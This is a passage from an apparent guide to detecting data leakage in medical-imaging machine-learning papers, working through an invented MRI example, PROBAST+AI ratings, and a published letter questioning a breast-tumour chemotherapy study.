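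Even an accurate program would have the same limits as the checklist. It could find the sentence "we split the data by patient", but it could not verify the claim from the manuscript alone. That would require a list of the images in each set, with a code for each patient. A journal could then run a simple comparison of the patient codes, without a language model, on every submission that includes such a list.

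## Checking a published paper for these failures

Readers can often find many of the faults described so far by checking a paper's numbers with a calculator. In one invented example, researchers had 1,200 MRI slices from 60 patients, half of them with a tumour. They report augmenting the slices to 6,000, splitting them 80:20 and reaching 98.5% accuracy on 1,200 test images. They give no other details of the test.

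### An order of work

It helps to start with the numbers, because they often rule out some readings of a vague methods section.

| Step | Invalidates the figure | Only adds doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the patients | – | Few patients, or only a count of images |
| 2. Reconcile the image totals | The score is impossible on the stated test set | Totals differ, perhaps because of exclusions |
| 3. Find the unit and time of the split | Images of one patient are in both sets | A "random split" with no unit |
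| 4. Find where augmentation occurs | The team made altered copies, then split them at random | No mention of the order |
| 5. Find what chose the final model | The test set chose it | No mention of a tuning set |
| 6. Look for intervals and an outside test | – | Either is missing |

An answer in the middle column means that the figure is not a fair estimate of accuracy on new patients. The network may still be useful, and the error in the figure may be small. For example, patient overlap barely changed the chest X-ray result described earlier because most patients had only one image.

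A figure may still be right even if the answer falls in the last column. Some of these gaps are easy to fill. For example, if a paper gives the number of test patients and the number of correct diagnoses, readers can calculate the missing confidence interval.

### Working through the invented paper

The 60 patients supplied 20 slices each, and augmentation turned each slice into five images, including the original. A fifth of the original slices would be 240 images, but the paper has 1,200 test images, which is a fifth of the 6,000 images after augmentation. At least four procedures would produce these totals.

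| What the team may have done | Test set | Related images in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled all 6,000 images and took a fifth | About 240 originals and 960 altered copies | Other versions of nearly every test image |
| Set aside 240 slices at random, then made four copies of every slice in each set | 240 originals and 960 altered copies | Other slices of the same patients |
| Set aside 12 patients, then made four copies of every slice in each set | 240 originals and 960 altered copies | None |
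| Trained on the 4,800 altered copies and tested on the originals | 1,200 originals | Four copies of every test image |

The test set therefore contains altered copies unless the team tested on the originals of its own training images, which would be the worst leak. The wording suggests that the team shuffled all 6,000 images. If so, by the sibling formula given earlier, only about two of the 1,200 test images would have no other version in the training set.

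Of these procedures, only setting aside whole patients avoids leakage, and it would have left about 12 patients for testing. Wrongly treating the 1,200 images as independent gives a 95% interval for accuracy of 97.6% to 99.0%. If the interval were calculated from patients, it would be 76% to 100% even if the network had diagnosed all 12 correctly. If six of those 12 had tumours, the lower limit for sensitivity would be 61%.

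A reader can also check whether the reported accuracy is possible for the number of test images. An accuracy of 98.5% on 1,200 images means 1,182 correct answers. No number of correct answers out of 240 gives 98.5%, since 236 gives 98.3% and 237 gives 98.8%. If the authors later replied that they had tested only on the 240 unaltered slices, something in their account would have to be wrong.

The free program *mlscorecheck* (2023) checks whether a test could have produced the scores reported for it. The user enters the scores, their rounding and a description of the test. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes the method, which converts scores back into counts. For example, sensitivity times the number of diseased cases gives the number of diseased cases the network found. A mismatch shows an error in the scores or the description,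 but a study with data leakage can easily pass, because its scores did come from its test.

The 80:20 split leaves no separate tuning set. The team may have fixed the number of epochs in advance, used some of the training images for tuning, or kept the version of the model that scored best on the test set. The paper also reports no external test and doesn't state whether the patients with and without tumours came from the same hospital.

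So the 98.5% is probably inflated, but nobody can work out the true figure from the paper. A reader could ask the authors:

1. How many patients are in the test set, and do any of them also have images in the training set?
2. Did you augment before or after the split?
3. Which images did you use to decide when to stop training and which version to keep?
4. How many test patients did the network diagnose correctly, using only unaltered slices?
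5. Which hospitals supplied the patients with tumours, and which supplied the others?
6. Can you share a list of the images in each set, with a code for each patient?

### How PROBAST+AI rates a study

Reviewers who assess many papers use a risk-of-bias tool to make such judgements more consistent. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated the tool that Roberts and colleagues had applied to the COVID-19 models. The updated tool has 16 questions on how a team built its model and 18 on how the team tested it. Reviewers use the first set to rate the model's quality and the second to rate the risk of bias in the published figure. The ratings are separate because a model's quality doesn't depend on how well the team tested it.

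The questions cover four areas: the participants and data sources, the information given to the model, the outcome it predicts, and the analysis. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", "no information" and, for some questions, "not applicable". "Yes" is always the favourable answer. The assessor then rates the risk of bias in each area and overall.

| Rating | What it means |
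|---|---|
| Low | The assessor found no serious reason to think the figure is systematically wrong |
| High | The figure may be systematically too high or too low |
| Unclear | The paper gives too little information to judge |

Moons and colleagues let the assessor judge whether one "no" puts an area at high risk. Some reviewers are stricter. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, rated an area at high risk after a single "no" or "probably no". *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, also from 2026, rated a whole study at high risk if one area was. Moons and colleagues allow exceptions to that rule too. An assessor might rate the analysis at high risk because a study has no external test, but still rate the study at low risk overall if the dataset was large, the internal test was sound and the other areas were at low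 risk.

The leakage question is whether there was evidence that the team *avoided* leakage, so the paper has to supply that evidence. For the invented paper, the answer is "probably no" because the team describes augmenting the images before splitting them, and a high rating for the analysis seems right. If the team had reported 240 test images and not mentioned patients, "no information" and an unclear rating would be more defensible.

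Moons and colleagues distinguish bias from imprecision, the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. But their questions about the analysis include one on sample size, so a small study can still be rated worse on its analysis even if it separates training and test data cleanly. Readers should check the reason for a high risk-of-bias rating before assuming that the reported performance is inflated.

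### When missing information counts as high risk

Reviewers do not always apply the ratings "unclear" and "high" consistently. *Artificial intelligence-based tongue image analysis for non-invasive screening of gastric cancer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies that looked for stomach cancer and other digestive diseases in photographs of the tongue. Six reported keeping each patient's images in one set, and only two reported augmenting images after splitting the data by patient.

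The reviewers' rule was to rate an area "unclear" if the paper gave too little information to judge it. They also say they did not assume leakage just because a paper left out the details. Their ratings for two of the studies seem inconsistent with this.

| | Zhu and others (2022) | Yu and others (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 8:1:1, level not reported | 70:30, separation of participants not explicitly documented |
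| Timing of augmentation | Not reported | Unclear |
| Risk of bias in the analysis | High | Low |

Both studies look unclear on leakage by the reviewers' own rule, but the reviewers did not rate the analysis in any of the nine studies as unclear. Other weaknesses may have counted against Zhu and others, who had only 103 images of patients with cancer and no external test. But Yu and others also had no dedicated external test of their image model.

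The study by Zhu and others closely resembles the invented paper. They augmented 703 images to 4,375 and reported 93.6% accuracy. A test set of one tenth would contain about 70 images if drawn from the originals, or about 438 if drawn from the enlarged collection. No whole number of correct answers out of 70 or 71 gives 93.6%, but 410 out of 438 does. The test set therefore probably contained altered copies, unless the 93.6% is an average over several runs or classes. The calculation can't show whether the team augmented before or after the split.

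*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, mainly used the older PROBAST rather than the new tool. Many of the studies it covers predate the new tool and don't report safeguards against leakage, so the reviewers expected the new tool's ratings to reflect "underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". Using the older tool is fairer to those studies, but readers learn less about which figures they can trust.

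A reader deciding whether to rely on a figure can treat "unclear" and "high" ratings much the same, because neither gives good grounds for trusting the figure. The difference matters more to the researchers, since "high" suggests they did something wrong.

### A letter about suspected leakage

Ha, Chin and colleagues (2018), in *Prior to Initiation of Chemotherapy, Can We Predict Breast Tumor Response*, trained a network to predict how breast tumours would respond to chemotherapy, using MRI scans taken before treatment. Their dataset had 3,107 slices from 141 patients. The network distinguished between complete, partial and no response with about 88% accuracy, and its AUC was 0.98.

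Joren Brunekreef, a researcher at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, came across the paper in 2023 while working on a review. In the blog post *reporting concerns on data leakage*, Brunekreef argues that a single scan is unlikely to predict a tumour's response almost perfectly, because the response depends on many factors. The largest study found for the review had 536 patients, and none of its image-only models reached an AUC of 0.8. Ha and colleagues also did not mention patients when they described their split, so they may have split the slices, an average of 22 per patient, without keeping each patient's slices together.

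Brunekreef (2024), in *Letter to the Editor*, tested the idea on a public collection from Duke University, using 9,332 slices from 282 patients. The task was simpler, with only two outcomes: complete response (22% of patients) or remaining disease (78%). Brunekreef trained the same type of network with each kind of split.

| Split | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| By patient | 69% | 0.42 |
| By slice | 97% | 0.99 |

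Always predicting remaining disease would have been right for 78% of patients, so the network had learned nothing useful about new patients. The experiment shows that a slice-level split can produce a near-perfect score on this kind of task. It can't establish that Ha and colleagues split their data this way, and the letter calls leakage a conjecture.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | The paper appears online |
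| September 2023 | Brunekreef posts a comment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers |
| From late November 2023 | Brunekreef emails the corresponding author twice |
| 11 December 2023 | Brunekreef contacts the journal's editors, who agree to investigate |
| Some time later | The editors decide to leave the paper as it is and invite a letter |
| 10 April 2024 | Brunekreef submits the letter, with five co-signers |
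| 30 April 2024 | The journal publishes it |

The process took about seven months from the first comment. The letter appeared five and a half years after the paper, and by then other papers had cited the original 125 times. Ha and colleagues had not replied to the comment or the emails when the letter came out, and the journal's page for the letter shows no reply from them. Making the letter free to read would have cost Brunekreef $4,390, so the journal put it behind a paywall. Someone who reads only the original paper may never learn of the concern.

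Adding up the slice counts in the original paper provides evidence not used in the letter. Ha and colleagues describe testing five models on the same held-out fifth of the data. Their results table gives the average number of test slices for each combination of true and predicted response, and these averages add up to 621.4. If all five models had the same test set, the total would be a whole number. The total is instead exactly a fifth of 3,107, which fits ordinary five-fold cross-validation over all the slices.

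The table also gives indirect evidence that the data were split by slice, balanced by outcome, rather than by patient. The 46 patients with a complete response had about 20 slices each. They can't be divided evenly into five groups, and tumours differ in size, so under a patient-level split the number of their slices in the test set would probably vary by 20 or more between rounds. The number that the network classified correctly would vary with it, but that number averaged 160.2 with a standard deviation of only 4.4.

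The sensitivity doesn't match the table either. The text gives 73.9% for complete response, which would mean about 133 correct slices per round, but the table has 160. Ha and colleagues may have used different thresholds for the two results. The mismatches show that the description is incomplete or contains errors, but we can't determine the true accuracy from them.

### What reviewers can demand

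Readers have to trust that the team's program did what the paper describes, and they can't see how many versions of the network the team tried and discarded. Peer reviewers can check more, because they can ask for evidence while the team still needs the journal to accept the paper.

The most useful thing to request is a split file, the list of images and patient codes described earlier. If the dataset includes augmented images, the file should also identify the original image for each copy. Such a file would probably have settled the question about the chemotherapy study.

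Reviewers can also ask for the code. Without running it, they can find the line that splits the data, check whether it shuffles patients or images, and see whether augmentation happens before the split. The code may also show which images were used to choose the final model. Reviewers can't be sure that they have received the version that produced the published results, so they should check that its output matches the split file.

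Language models may help with a first reading. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws* (2026) tested several models on a published paper about recognising gestures for rescue drones, and each identified the problem as non-independent training and test data. A test on one flawed paper can't show how often the models would wrongly report flaws in sound papers.

If doubt remains, reviewers can ask for the random-label test described earlier. A single run may not be enough for a small study. With 12 test patients and two equally likely diagnoses, a network that guesses once per patient has about a 7% chance of getting at least nine right, so 75% accuracy would not prove a leak. The team should repeat the test with several sets of random diagnoses and report the average, which should be close to 50% if the split has no leak.
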